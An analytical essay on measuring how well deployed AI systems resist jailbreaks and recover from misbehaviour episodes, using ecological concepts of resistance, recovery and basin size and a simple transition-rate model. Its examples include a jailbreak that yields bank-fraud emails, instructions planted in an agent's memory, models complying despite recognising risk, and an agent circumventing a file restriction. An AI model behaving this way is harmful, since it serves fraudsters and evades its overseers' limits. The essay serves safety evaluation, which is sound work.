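# Measuring resistance separately from recovery in deployed AI safety

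## Resistance, return and basin size in ecology

People often sum up the safety of a deployed AI system, meaning one that the public or a business already uses, as the share of its responses that are unsafe. This rate combines how often the system fails with how long each failure lasts. Suppose two chat services each produce 100,000 responses a day, of which 100 are unsafe. On the first, 100 different conversations each contain a single unsafe response, and the response after it is fine. On the second, only two conversations go wrong, but each stays wrong for 50 responses. Both services have a rate of 0.1 per cent, but the first operator would gain most from a model that fails less often, while the second, whose model already fails rarely, needs a way to end a failure once it has begun.

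Since the 1970s, ecologists studying forests, fisheries and lakes have distinguished how well a system withstands a disturbance, how fast and how fully it returns afterwards, and how far a disturbance can push it before it no longer returns. Their definitions apply to AI with some adjustment.

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get a model to produce something its developer has prohibited. The methods in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) range from translation and fictional scenarios to persuasion and automated search. A misbehaviour episode lasts from a system's first unsafe act until it returns to safe behaviour, or until observation ends if it doesn't return. A jailbreak can start an episode, but episodes can also happen without an attacker. For example, a model that carries out tasks with software tools may take a harmful step nobody asked for.

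The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked requests, that produce a prohibited response. An evaluator who tries each of 100 forbidden requests ten times, and succeeds exactly once on 50 of them, can report 5 per cent (per attempt) or 50 per cent (per request). The rate also depends on the content of the requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that an earlier study's rate of above 0.80 for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rests on invalid measurement, because many supposedly harmful prompts in such studies are not harmful.

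Evaluators often use a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, to judge each response. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes Meta's Llama Guard 2, which also identifies the category of violation, and *TRACE* (2026) covers similar classifiers from NVIDIA and Alibaba. Guard models make mistakes, and if one makes more of them on system A's responses than on system B's, the comparison is biased even when the attacks were identical.

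Even a perfect classifier would not solve the opening problem, because an attack success rate counts the responses that went wrong and contains no information about the responses that came next.

### Two meanings of resilience

The ecological vocabulary starts with *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973), which separated two kinds of behaviour that ecologists had treated as one. Stability, in Holling's usage, is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system that returns faster is more stable. Resilience is a system's ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships between its populations.

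Holling's main example is the spruce budworm, an insect that lives in the forests of eastern Canada. It is very rare for decades at a time. Then, when a run of dry years coincides with mature stands of balsam fir, predators and parasites can no longer control its numbers, and it kills most of the mature fir. There had been six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. Holling called this forest highly unstable but said the instability makes it enormously resilient, because the outbreaks stop the fir from crowding out spruce and birch.

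Lake Michigan trout are the opposite case. Catches fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then collapsed to near extinction by the 1950s. The apparent trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasite whose numbers in the lake were still very small. In Holling's interpretation, decades of fishing had already moved the trout close to the edge of their domain of attraction (also called a basin of attraction), the set of conditions from which a system returns to where it was. The catch figures did not show this. Holling therefore proposed measuring resilience by the area of the domain and the height of the lowest point on its rim. The domain is usually pictured as a bowl holding a ball, which can escape even a wide bowl if there is a deep notch in the side.

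Other ecologists use "resilience" to mean the rate at which a variable returns to its reference condition after a disturbance. *Unifying the concepts of stability and resilience in ecology* (Van Meerbeek, Jucker and Svenning, 2021) cites a 1984 review by the ecologist Stuart Pimm for this definition, which is close to what Holling had called stability. Pimm's 1991 version, which the technical appendix *Return times and resilience* quotes and criticises, makes resilience easy to estimate by recording how long a displacement takes to shrink to some fixed fraction of its starting size.

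The criticism is mathematical. If a displacement y shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, so that dy/dt = −ry, it falls to a fraction f of its starting value in time ln(1/f)/r. Halving the displacement therefore takes 0.69/r whether the original disturbance was small or huge, so the single number r describes the system.

This convenience disappears when the system has a threshold beyond which it does not come back. A simple model with a threshold at y = a is dy/dt = −ry(1 − y/a). A small displacement still halves in about 0.69/r. A displacement 90 per cent of the way to the threshold takes about 2.4/r to halve, and one 99 per cent of the way takes about 4.6/r. Beyond the threshold, the displacement grows. So a system can return quickly from every small disturbance tried on it and still have a threshold close by. *Return times and resilience* notes that nobody would need to take precautions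 if stability to small disturbances implied stability to large ones.

Two decades after the original paper, Holling (1996) gave the rival meanings separate names in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. Engineering resilience concerns behaviour near an equilibrium and is measured by resistance to disturbance and speed of return. Ecological resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before its structure changes. According to Holling, the choice between them depends on whether the system has more than one stable state. If it has only one, only measures such as return time are available.

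The separate names did not end the confusion, and engineering resilience itself combined two quantities. Van Meerbeek and colleagues attribute the lasting confusion to two research communities that developed in parallel. They mapped 2,028 articles from ecological and multidisciplinary journals and found very weak citation links between work on systems near equilibrium and work on shifts between states. Each community therefore had little chance to notice that the other was also using the word "resilience". Both senses appear in *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025), while *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) lists basin size, distance to the boundary, basin depth and rate of return as measures of resilience that researchers have used. Hodgson, McDonald and Hosken (2015), in *What do you mean, 'resilient'?*,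 recommend another usage, in which resilience consists of both resistance and recovery. The word has also reached AI safety, where *R²AI* (2025) has "resistant and resilient AI" in its title and cites Holling's 1973 paper.

In *Measuring resilience is essential to understand it* (2019), Pimm, Donohue and colleagues objected that Holling's sense of resilience depends on tipping points. They think the evidence for tipping points is fairly limited, and that nobody can know where they lie in advance without models and experiments. They cite a detailed reanalysis that emphatically rejects the budworm as an example of flipping between states. They also argue that fish stocks that fail to rebound after a collapse may still be under fishing pressure or may have evolved. Holling had answered part of this in 1973 by noting that some Great Lakes stocks stayed low after fishing eased. Still, the objection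 seems right as a rule of method: a large and lasting change is weak evidence of a second stable state until someone has checked that the disturbance stopped.

### Five properties instead of one word

Van Meerbeek and colleagues divide the subject into five properties and use "resilience" only for the rate of return. The term "return rate" means the same thing without the other associations of "resilience".

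Resistance is a system's ability to withstand change during a disturbance, so a meadow that loses a tenth of its biomass in a drought is more resistant than one that loses half. Return rate is how fast the system then moves back. Completeness of recovery is how close its final condition is to its original one. The other two properties concern the edge of the basin. Latitude is how far the system itself can move and still return, while tolerance is how large a disturbance it can take without shifting to another state. For a dry shrubland, latitude is how much shrub cover it can lose before it becomes desert, and tolerance is how much grazing it can take before that happens.

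All of this assumes a reference condition, which is how the system behaves when undisturbed, and this can change over time. In one of their two case studies, Van Meerbeek and colleagues examined 219 pines in central Spain that had survived the severe drought of 2005. Growing trees have no resting state to return to, so the team modelled each tree's long-term growth curve from its rings and measured departure and return against that curve. Trees in mixed stands were generally less resistant to the drought than trees growing among their own species, but in one of the two pine species they also recovered faster. Measuring only the drop or only the rebound would have missed part of the effect of mixing species.

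The pines illustrate what Van Meerbeek and colleagues mean when they call the five properties "conceptually independent". A system may be hard to move and very slow to return, or it may be severely displaced and return slowly but still recover completely. The properties are defined independently, but they often correlate in practice. Because those correlations can change with the type of disturbance, Van Meerbeek and colleagues distrust attempts to reduce stability to one score.

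The way recovery is measured can also create a false correlation between resistance and recovery. Pimm and colleagues point out that a system that falls further has more to regain, so total recovery time partly measures resistance. Their remedy is to time the recovery of a fixed fraction of the loss. The Dow Jones share index fell 14 per cent after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and took seven trading days to regain half of that. In the crash of 1987 it fell 23 per cent and took 85 days to regain half, about twelve times as long for a fall less than twice as large.

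Ecologists make a similar complaint about variability over time, which combines resistance and speed of return in one measure, much as an overall share of unsafe responses does. That measure may mostly reflect resistance. *Predicting temporal stability and resilience from resistance and recovery* reports that resistance alone could often predict how steady a system was over time. If something similar held for AI services, an overall unsafe share would mostly reflect resistance, and slow recovery could go unnoticed. However, the finding comes from ecology and may not apply to AI services.

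The type of disturbance also matters. A pulse is brief, like a fire or a flood. A press, such as habitat loss, continues while the response is being observed. A ramp grows over time, and the standard example is climate warming. These labels depend on the time scale, so a week of heavy rain is a pulse for a forest but a press for a mayfly.

Holling's 1996 account of African grasslands shows how much the difference can matter. Wild herds grazed the land in short, intense bouts, which favoured hardy, deep-rooted grasses. Between bouts, more productive but drought-sensitive grasses recovered. Ranchers replaced this pattern with moderate grazing all year round, and the productive grasses displaced the hardy ones. A drought that the grassland could once have survived could now turn it into woody shrubland.

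A press also complicates measurement. After a pulse, one can wait for the largest departure from the reference condition and call that the damage. Under a press, the damage may still be growing when the study ends, so Van Meerbeek and colleagues advise measuring it at a standard time after onset. For AI, a user who renews the attack at every turn is a press. A single hostile message looks like a pulse, but in most chat systems it stays in the text that the model reads before each later response.

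### Lake Veluwe

In their other case study, Van Meerbeek and colleagues apply the properties to Lake Veluwe, a shallow Dutch lake created by land reclamation in 1957. At first its water was clear, and stoneworts, a kind of submerged plant, covered its bed. Phosphorus from sewage works and farmland then fed algae, the water turned turbid, and the plants disappeared. The researchers describe the lake by its plant cover and treat phosphorus concentration as the disturbance. Their reference condition is 80 per cent cover at 0.05 milligrams of phosphorus per litre.

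Resistance to the phosphorus was 0, on a scale where 1 means no change and 0 a complete loss. By 1973 almost no plants remained. The return rate over the following year was also 0. In 1990, the first year plant cover was coming back, the rate was 0.08, equivalent to regaining about 15 per cent of the lost cover. Latitude was 0.4, equivalent to a fall from 80 to about 60 per cent cover before the lake tipped. Tolerance was 1.25, so an average phosphorus increase of 125 per cent over six years was enough to tip it. Completeness of recovery could not be calculated because the lake had not settled into a new equilibrium when the data ended.

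The return rate of 0 describes 1974, but the authorities did not cut the phosphorus load until 1979, so the press disturbance was still under way. The zero therefore reflects the continuing pollution more than the lake itself, and it doesn't show how fast the lake would recover once the pollution stopped.

The monitoring data come from a 2007 paper by Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*. They count the lake as clear until 1970, although its plants were thinning well before that, and as turbid from 1971 to 1985. The later account by Van Meerbeek and colleagues dates the shift to 1964. The dates presumably differ partly because one marks the start of the decline and the other its end. The early record is also rough, because nobody measured the plants for most of the 1960s and the team estimated their cover from counts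 of the waterbirds that eat them.

Ibelings and colleagues report "full recovery" from 1996 onwards, whereas Van Meerbeek and colleagues could not compute recovery at all. The two findings need not conflict. Ibelings and colleagues had a list of criteria for the clear state, including visibility of more than a metre and plant cover above 30 per cent, and the lake met them. Van Meerbeek and colleagues needed a settled value of plant cover to compare with the original 80 per cent. Whether the lake had recovered depended on which variable was measured and how close to its original condition the lake had to return.

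The plants had vanished at phosphorus levels above 0.20 milligrams per litre and returned only below 0.10. Ecologists call this hysteresis, and it means that undoing the original cause is not enough to reverse the change. After the 1979 cut, algae fell promptly to about a quarter of their peak, but the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding fish kept stirring up sediment. Clear water returned to the whole lake only after commercial fishing had removed much of the bream. By contrast, when dredging and record rainfall clouded the lake in 2002, it cleared again from 2003, once the dredging had finished. Ibelings and colleagues take this history as support for alternative stable states but concede that field data alone cannot prove them. Pimm and colleagues note that other researchers contest the idea for shallow lakes in general.

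### From five properties to three quantities

For a deployed AI system, the five properties reduce to resistance, recovery and basin size. Tolerance supplements basin size when the disturbance has a natural scale, such as the number of attempts. There appears to be no published standard for reporting all three for a deployed system, so the translation below is a proposal.

| Property in ecology | Quantity for a deployed AI system | What an observer would record |
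|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Resistance | The chance that one attack attempt does not produce a prohibited response |
| Return rate | Recovery (speed) | Progress back towards the reference condition per turn, hour or day |
| Completeness of recovery | Recovery (extent) | The gap that remains between settled behaviour and the reference condition |
| Latitude | Basin size | The share of disturbed states from which the system returns without outside help |
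| Tolerance | Tolerance, alongside basin size | The largest disturbance that does not shift the system to another lasting state |

The reference condition for a deployed AI system is its behaviour in ordinary use, which will rarely be flawless. If a service normally gives an unsafe response to one request in a thousand, it has fully recovered from an attack when it returns to that rate, even if the rate is unsatisfactory. The baseline can also change over time, as a pine's growth rate does, because developers update their models.

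Speed and extent both describe a return, but each needs its own number and a statement of what is returning. In Lake Veluwe, algae declined years before the water cleared. Similarly, one conversation may return to safe behaviour while the service as a whole remains just as vulnerable to the next attacker.

Latitude is the hardest property to carry over from ecology to AI because it is a distance along one axis, such as plant cover, and the state of a conversation has no obvious single axis. Even in ecology, a system may be close to the edge of its basin in one direction and far from it in another. Basin size avoids this problem because it is the share of disturbed states, drawn from a stated distribution, from which the system returns. It derives from the area that Holling proposed to measure in 1973, through a quantity called basin stability, which Van Meerbeek and colleagues list as related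 to both latitude and tolerance.

That definition requires the system to return without outside help. Lake Veluwe came back after people had cut the phosphorus, flushed the lake and fished out the bream, so its return is evidence about recovery under management but provides little evidence about the size of the basin. Similarly, an operator who ends an episode by suspending the user's account has restored the service, but the model's own ability to return remains unknown.

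## What recovery could mean after a jailbreak or a misbehaviour episode

Whether suspending an account counts as recovery depends on how "the system" is defined. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a system as anything that interacts with other systems across a boundary, and they treat its components as systems too. An evaluator therefore has to choose a boundary before measuring recovery.

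### Five levels

A deployed AI system can fail and recover on at least five levels. Researchers have studied recovery on some of them, but the division into levels is a proposal.

| Level | State to track | Reference condition | Disturbance | What does the recovering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | The reasoning so far | Reasoning that leads to a safe answer | A hostile prompt, or a wrong turn in the model's own reasoning | The model, or software that steers it |
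| Conversation | Whether each response is safe, and the text that has built up | Responses in ordinary conversations | One or more hostile messages | The model, unless the user simply stops |
| Agent with lasting memory | Stored notes and files, and the actions that follow from them | Memory and behaviour before the bad entry | A planted instruction, or a wrong conclusion that the agent saved | The agent, or an operator who restores an earlier copy |
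| Model version | Failure rates on a fixed set of requests and attacks | The rates of an earlier, approved version | Retraining that weakens refusals | The developer |
| Service | Unsafe responses that reach users, across all accounts | The usual rate before the attack spread | A jailbreak that passes from user to user | Staff, classifiers, account rules and model updates |

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a model can go wrong and recover within a single response, before the answer begins. Sometimes the reasoning itself causes the failure. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes models that correctly recognise a request as risky and then comply anyway. Every model it covers added a warning and answered in more than 55 per cent of these cases.

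Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, trained three open models to turn back from unsafe reasoning. A guard model checked the reasoning as it appeared, and the training software cut it off at the first unsafe point. The model then had to continue from there, and on harmful requests it was rewarded only if it ended with a safe answer. Zhang and colleagues measure recovery as the share of unsafe reasoning traces that still end in a safe response. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), software redirects the first few steps of reasoning from outside the model, and attack success falls steeply within three steps. Both methods produce safe answers, but only the first provides evidence about whether a model can recover without help.

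Someone who sees only the answers would record these cases as failed attacks, so recovery within a response looks like resistance at the level of the conversation. Similarly, a classifier that stops an unsafe response before delivery turns the model's failure into a success for the service. Avižienis and colleagues note that repair requires an outside agent, such as a technician, but if technicians count as part of a larger system, their work is a form of fault tolerance within that system. Two evaluators can therefore classify the same event differently unless they state which level they are assessing.

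Persistent memory makes it harder to restore an agent's normal behaviour by starting a new session. For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices might read a document containing a planted instruction and save a note that payments to one supplier need no approval. Every later session would load that note, so closing the current one wouldn't help. Deleting the note would stop further unapproved payments but wouldn't recover the money already sent.

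Two versions of a model could fail a test equally often and still need very different amounts of work to repair. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compares models that comply with harmful requests after different kinds of retraining. Models retrained by reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen outputs, kept much of the internal structure behind refusals. Models retrained to imitate examples had changed more broadly, and targeted repair worked much less well on them.

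### A model without memory

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds and the user then opens a new conversation. A model without lasting memory carries nothing over, so it answers ordinary requests and refuses prohibited ones just as it did before. Its behaviour has returned completely and immediately to the reference condition, but nobody has fixed the vulnerability, so the same hostile message works again when the user pastes it in.

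Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the cause of a problem, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the point at which the service stops being correct. A fault is active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise. In a jailbreak, the weakness in the model is the fault, and the conversation that now contains the attack is the error. Opening a new conversation clears the error, and the fault goes dormant until someone sends the message again. Avižienis and colleagues define "system recovery" as handling errors and then handling faults, so a new conversation completes only the first half.

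Ecologists usually define recovery less strictly than engineers do. They consider a pine recovered once it regains its expected growth after a drought, even if the next drought would hurt it just as much. Neither usage is wrong, but a claim that a model "recovered" means much more in the engineering sense.

Every memoryless model returns to its reference condition in a new conversation, however weak its defences, so that return cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one. A return rate is informative only where a disturbed state can persist, such as within a conversation, in an agent's memory or across a service.

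Starting a new conversation doesn't erase what the attacker learned, either. The user still knows that the wording works and can pass it on. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, note that people with no harmful plans may find and share jailbreaks that others then use. Even if the model has returned to its original state, more people may be able to jailbreak it than before.

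### Four meanings of recovery

At any level, "recovered" can mean that safe behaviour has resumed, that the operator has contained further use, that the developer has repaired the weakness, or that someone has undone the harm. Computer security already separates some of this work. Guidance by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats incident detection, response and recovery as distinct activities.

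An invented case shows how far the four meanings can diverge. On Monday morning, a user finds a wording that gets a chat service to write fraudulent emails in a bank's name. The user collects twenty emails in half an hour, then asks for help with a holiday, and the model helps as usual. That evening the user posts the wording on a forum, and by Wednesday 300 other accounts have used it. The operator suspends those accounts and blocks the wording on Wednesday afternoon, but a reworded version still works. A week after the first attack, the developer releases a model that refuses the original wording and every variant in a large set of tests. By then, forty of the bank's customers have lost money, and the bank has refunded thirty of them.

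| Question | Monday noon | Wednesday evening | The following Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has safe behaviour resumed in the first conversation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has the operator contained further use? | No | Partly | Yes |
| Has the developer repaired the weakness? | No | No | Yes, as far as the tests reach |
| Has anyone undone the harm? | No | No | Partly |

The operator could truthfully report that recovery took half an hour, that it took a week, or that it is still incomplete. The four events also don't have to happen in this order. If the operator had suspended the first account in the middle of the conversation, that user would have lost access before the model produced another safe response. The bank could have refunded everyone before the weakness was fixed. A developer can also repair the newest version while some business customers still run the old one, so repair comes before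 containment.

Containment and repair are easy to confuse when the operator's fix is technical. Avižienis and colleagues observe that maintenance staff often isolate a fault with a workaround or patch before they remove it. Blocking one wording of a request is that kind of workaround, because the model would still write the emails for anyone who phrased the request differently. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested methods of updating defences from a few examples of a jailbreak and found that the methods differed in how well they handled attacks unlike those examples. A convincing test of repair therefore needs new variants as well as the original attack.

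A recovery test also needs ordinary requests. Avižienis and colleagues say engineers should check that removing a fault had no unwanted consequences. If the updated model refuses to help the bank's own staff write to customers, the developer has removed the weakness but also part of the service. The reference condition should include useful answers as well as safe ones, since otherwise a model that refused everything would count as fully recovered.

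### When the attack stops first

The model behaved safely again on Monday because the user stopped asking for fraudulent emails and asked for holiday advice. It could have given safe holiday advice at any time, even during the attack, so the answer is almost no evidence of recovery. The evidence would be much stronger if the user had kept pressing for fraudulent emails and the model had begun to refuse. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) separate these two paths in recorded conversations. In one of their examples, the model may have appeared to recover only because the user stopped attacking.

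It is still worth measuring whether the model returns to its normal behaviour after an attack stops, because the hostile text may continue to affect it. One way to test this is to send a plain request for something prohibited, without the wording that made the attack work. A harmless question wouldn't show whether the model had returned to normal. The model would refuse the prohibited request in a new conversation, so if it complies after the attack, the earlier text is still affecting it. If it refuses, it has returned to normal in at least that respect.

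In a test, the evaluator chooses the message that follows the misbehaviour, but in deployment the user does, and the choice often depends on whether the attack worked. A user who has obtained everything they wanted may thank the model and leave, so a successful attack can produce a very short episode. A user whose requests the model keeps refusing may keep trying for an hour. Ranking services by average episode length, with shorter episodes counted as better, could therefore reward the service that gives attackers what they want fastest.

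Misbehaviour without an attacker raises the same problem. Suppose an agent lacks permission to open a file, finds a way around the restriction, and behaves properly once someone grants access. It may have stopped only because the restriction was gone. To find out, an evaluator would have to leave the restriction in place and see whether the agent stops circumventing it, or impose a similar one later.

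### Harm that cannot be undone

One could object that recovery doesn't help where harm is irreversible. If a model has given someone the missing step in making a dangerous weapon, that person still has the information no matter how good the model's next response is. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) take this objection seriously in *R²AI*, even though they want AI systems that recover. They take inspiration from the immune system but warn that biological systems can tolerate individual failures, whereas advanced AI must avoid irreversible catastrophic ones.

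The objection holds for the fourth meaning of recovery, since nobody can undo a disclosure. It is weaker for containment and repair, which limit how often the harm recurs and how many people it involves. Suppose 10 new people a day use a jailbreak to obtain something harmful. If the operator closes it after 2 days instead of 30, 20 people have the material instead of 300. The first 20 disclosures are permanent, but faster recovery prevents the other 280.

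Some serious harms also require prolonged help. Clymer and colleagues model beginners who would need at least two weeks to attempt large-scale harm with an AI assistant. Their hypothetical developer suspends and bans suspicious accounts, which is containment, and retrains the model and its classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, which is an attempt at repair. When they simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, which unlocks every prohibited request, risk passes the acceptable threshold three months later. A developer who takes one month to respond would have time to improve the safeguards or, failing that, restrict access.

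Those figures illustrate the argument, and Clymer and colleagues describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt the harm or when they start. This seems optimistic, because a widely shared method could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and the three months could then shrink considerably.

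The reply fails altogether when a few requests are enough to cause the harm, because the damage may be complete before anyone notices the first one. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make for such harms, and they leave open how to handle harms that develop faster than a developer can respond. *Rapid Response* likewise treats the value of quick fixes as dependent on whether individual failures are low-stakes.

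Copying also limits what recovery can achieve. The calculation with 20 and 300 people assumed that each of them had to get the material from the service. If the first recipient posts it online, the number of people who see it no longer depends on when the operator acts. An operator also cannot repair copies of a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the release of such open-weight models irreversible for policy purposes and notes that bad actors can remove their safety protections.

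How much recovery helps depends on the harm. It can help considerably against fraud, harassment or any other misuse that needs repeated access. When information is dangerous after one disclosure, nearly all the protection has to come from resistance, so a fast recovery shouldn't offset a poor resistance score. Averaging over both kinds of harm would hide this difference.

### When the reference condition is faulty

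Recovery is desirable only if the system returns to a good state. Standish, Hobbs and colleagues (2014), in *Resilience in ecology*, point out that degraded ecosystems can be as resilient as healthy ones, or more so. They use "resilience" in Holling's sense of tolerating disturbance without changing state. In one seagrass system they cite, the loss of plants made the water cloudier, which caused further plant loss and kept the system degraded. They call resilience "unhelpful" when it maintains a state that managers are trying to leave.

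An AI service could behave the same way. Suppose a developer finds that a chat model flatters its users and retrains it to stop. Users rate flattering answers higher, the developer uses those ratings in the next round of training, and within two months the flattery is back. If the old behaviour is the reference condition, the correction counts as the disturbance and the return of the flattery counts as a full recovery. An evaluator who computed only the return rate would record the failed correction as a strength.

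More often, the reference condition will be merely mediocre. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight systems on hazardous prompts, first in plain form and then with jailbreaks. The average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. A system that returned from 18.65 to 11.08 per cent would have recovered fully but would still respond unsafely to about one in nine of the plain prompts. The true rates may be lower, because the automated judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe. Hazardous prompts are also much rarer in ordinary use. Still, the example shows that finding a return to normal does not establish an acceptable level of safety.

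After an episode, it would help to compare the system's behaviour with both its earlier behaviour and a stated requirement. If the limit is one unsafe response in 10,000, a service that returns to its usual rate of one in 1,000 is still at ten times the limit. The requirement can also be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system follows a specification that did not adequately describe the system's purpose, and they expect specifications to contain faults just as systems do.

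Someone also has to decide what is desirable. Standish and colleagues warn that groups disagree about what makes an ecosystem desirable, and that using the language of resilience can impose one group's vision on the rest. A developer, a business customer and a regulator may likewise disagree about which requests a model should refuse. An evaluator can't settle that disagreement by measurement, but can state whose requirement the comparison uses.

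Sometimes the right response to an incident is to change the reference condition against which recovery is measured. Sun and colleagues propose a "reset-and-recover" mechanism for dangers that existing safeguards do not cover. The system halts, its safety margin is redefined to account for the new threat, and development resumes from a newly verified checkpoint. Measured against the old behaviour, a successful reset would look like an incomplete recovery. However, an operator who can choose the reference condition after an incident can declare almost any outcome a full recovery. Recording the original condition before the incident and reporting later changes to it separately would guard against this.

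### Other uses of the words in AI safety

Sun and colleagues define the terms differently, using "resistance" for the capacity to withstand known threats and "resilience" for the capacity to recover, adapt and improve when facing unforeseen ones. Sun, Wang and colleagues keep this distinction in *Position*, the version of the paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML.

This distinction combines the question of whether anyone anticipated the threat with the question of whether the system withstood it or had to recover, and the two can have different answers. A model that refuses a new kind of attack at the first attempt has withstood an unforeseen threat and has nothing to recover from. A service that falls to a familiar attack and returns to normal within an hour has recovered from a known one. Neither case fits neatly into the paper's categories. The paper also classes halting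 unsafe behaviour as resistance, although halting usually contains a failure that has already begun. The distinction may be useful for planning research, since preparing for unknown attacks differs from defending against known ones, but it doesn't separate the quantities that an evaluator would need to measure.

Bengio and colleagues define a resilient society as one that can resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards, which makes resistance one part of resilience. Their glossary's slightly different definition leaves out "resist". Under either definition, the system under study includes banks, hospitals and public agencies as well as AI companies. In the case of the fraudulent emails, the bank's refunds would be evidence of societal resilience even if the chat service never repaired its model. The service could also repair its model quickly while the victims got no help.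 Where harm can be undone, this mostly happens at the societal level, but Bengio and colleagues report little concrete evidence on how well most measures to build societal resilience work for AI.

Maple and colleagues use "resilience" much more narrowly. Their "Resilience Gap" is the share of safe responses to plain prompts minus the share under attack, which averaged 7.57 percentage points. In ecological terms, this measures resistance. Each test consists of one prompt and one response, with no memory carried between tests, so there is no later behaviour to check for recovery.

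The gap can also mislead as a measure of safety, as Maple and colleagues recognise. A system that falls from 99 to 89 per cent safe responses has a gap of ten points, while one that falls from 70 to 65 has a gap of only five but is far less safe in both conditions. Three of the larger systems they tested even had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain prompts. This might be robustness, but the systems may also have misunderstood the altered prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, regardless of the request.

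## Formulas that keep resistance and recovery apart

The simplest way to measure resistance and recovery separately is to count how often each conversation goes from safe to unsafe between one turn and the next, and how often it goes from unsafe to safe. A turn is one user message and the response to it.

### A two-state model

Suppose every response is either safe or unsafe. Let p be the chance per turn that a conversation goes from safe to unsafe, and q the chance per turn that it goes back. A low p means high resistance, and a high q means fast recovery.

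If a share u of conversations is unsafe at one turn, the share at the next turn is u(1 − q) + (1 − u)p. The first term is the share that stayed unsafe, and the second is the share that just failed. The unsafe share stops changing when as many conversations fail as recover, which means (1 − u)p = uq. Solving for u gives a long-run unsafe share of p/(p + q).

An unsafe run lasts one turn with probability q, two turns with probability (1 − q)q, and so on. The mean length is 1/q, which doesn't depend on p.

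| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing per turn, p | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Chance of recovering per turn, q | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Long-run unsafe share | 20% | 20% |
| Mean unsafe run | 12.5 turns | 2.5 turns |
| New episodes per 1,000 turns | 16 | 80 |
| Unsafe runs of ten turns or more, per 1,000 turns | 7.6 | 0.8 |

Both systems are unsafe 20 per cent of the time, but A fails rarely and stays unsafe for a long time, while B fails often and recovers quickly. The long-run share of unsafe time depends only on the ratio of p to q, so either halving p or doubling q would reduce system A's share from 20 to 11 per cent. An operator who watched only the share couldn't tell which had happened.

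The two chat services that each gave 100 unsafe responses a day fit the same model. The one with isolated failures has a q of 1 and a p of about 1 in 1,000. The one with runs of 50 has a q of 0.02 and a p of about 1 in 50,000.

### Why the average curve misleads

Many services will have only aggregate data, such as the share of unsafe responses at each turn after an attack. How fast that share falls depends on both p and q, so it does not measure recovery alone. In the two-state model, subtracting the long-run share from both sides of the turn-to-turn equation shows that the gap between the current share and the long-run share is multiplied by 1 − p − q each turn. This factor is 0.90 for system A and 0.50 for system B. If an attack made every conversation unsafe, 67 per cent of A's conversations and 22.5 per cent of B's would be unsafe five turns after it ended.

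However, this factor depends on p as well as q. A system with p = 0.08 and q = 0.02 also has a factor of 0.90, so its average curve returns exactly as fast as system A's. But its unsafe runs last 50 turns on average, and its curve returns to a level of 80 per cent unsafe. Raising p while holding q fixed even makes the curve return faster, because it returns to a worse level.

The same problem affects a standard measure of return time. *Resilience of Dynamical Systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) describes it as the time a disturbance takes to shrink to 1/e, about 37 per cent, of its initial size. By that measure system A returns in 9.5 turns and system B in 1.4, but their mean unsafe runs last 12.5 and 2.5 turns.

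In principle, an evaluator could solve for p and q from the curve's long-run level and how fast it settles there. This works only if someone follows the curve until it settles and all conversations share the same constant p and q. If half the conversations recovered within a few turns and the other half never did, the average curve would drop quickly and then stall, just as it would if every conversation recovered halfway. Transitions in individual conversations would distinguish the two cases. Aggregate data are enough when p is close to zero after the attack, since the factor is then nearly 1 − q.

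### Rates during and after an attack

An attack changes both p and q, so a useful description needs at least four numbers: p and q during the attack, and p and q after it stops. Resistance is one minus the p during the attack. The q during the attack is the chance that the system starts refusing while the user is still pressing, and the q afterward is the chance that it returns to normal.

Suppose an attack lasts five turns, with p = 0.30 and q = 0.10, and is followed by ordinary use with p = 0.001 and q = 0.25. The unsafe share rises from 0.4 to 69 per cent during the attack, then falls to 17 per cent five turns after it ends. A single p and q fitted to the whole record would not describe either period.

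Researchers have published transition counts of this kind, but using them as a pair of measures, one for resistance and one for recovery, is a proposal. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, ran 500 scripted medical conversations with each of eight models. In the first message, a user with a serious illness announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for help with medication. Two follow-up messages seek the same help in different words, for example by asking what other patients take. An automated judge labelled each response as safe, unsafe or "leaky", meaning it disclosed some relevant information but not enough to act on. Their counts give the following chances.

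| Model | Safe first response, then unsafe second (p) | Unsafe second response, then safe third (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 22% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 63% | 16% |
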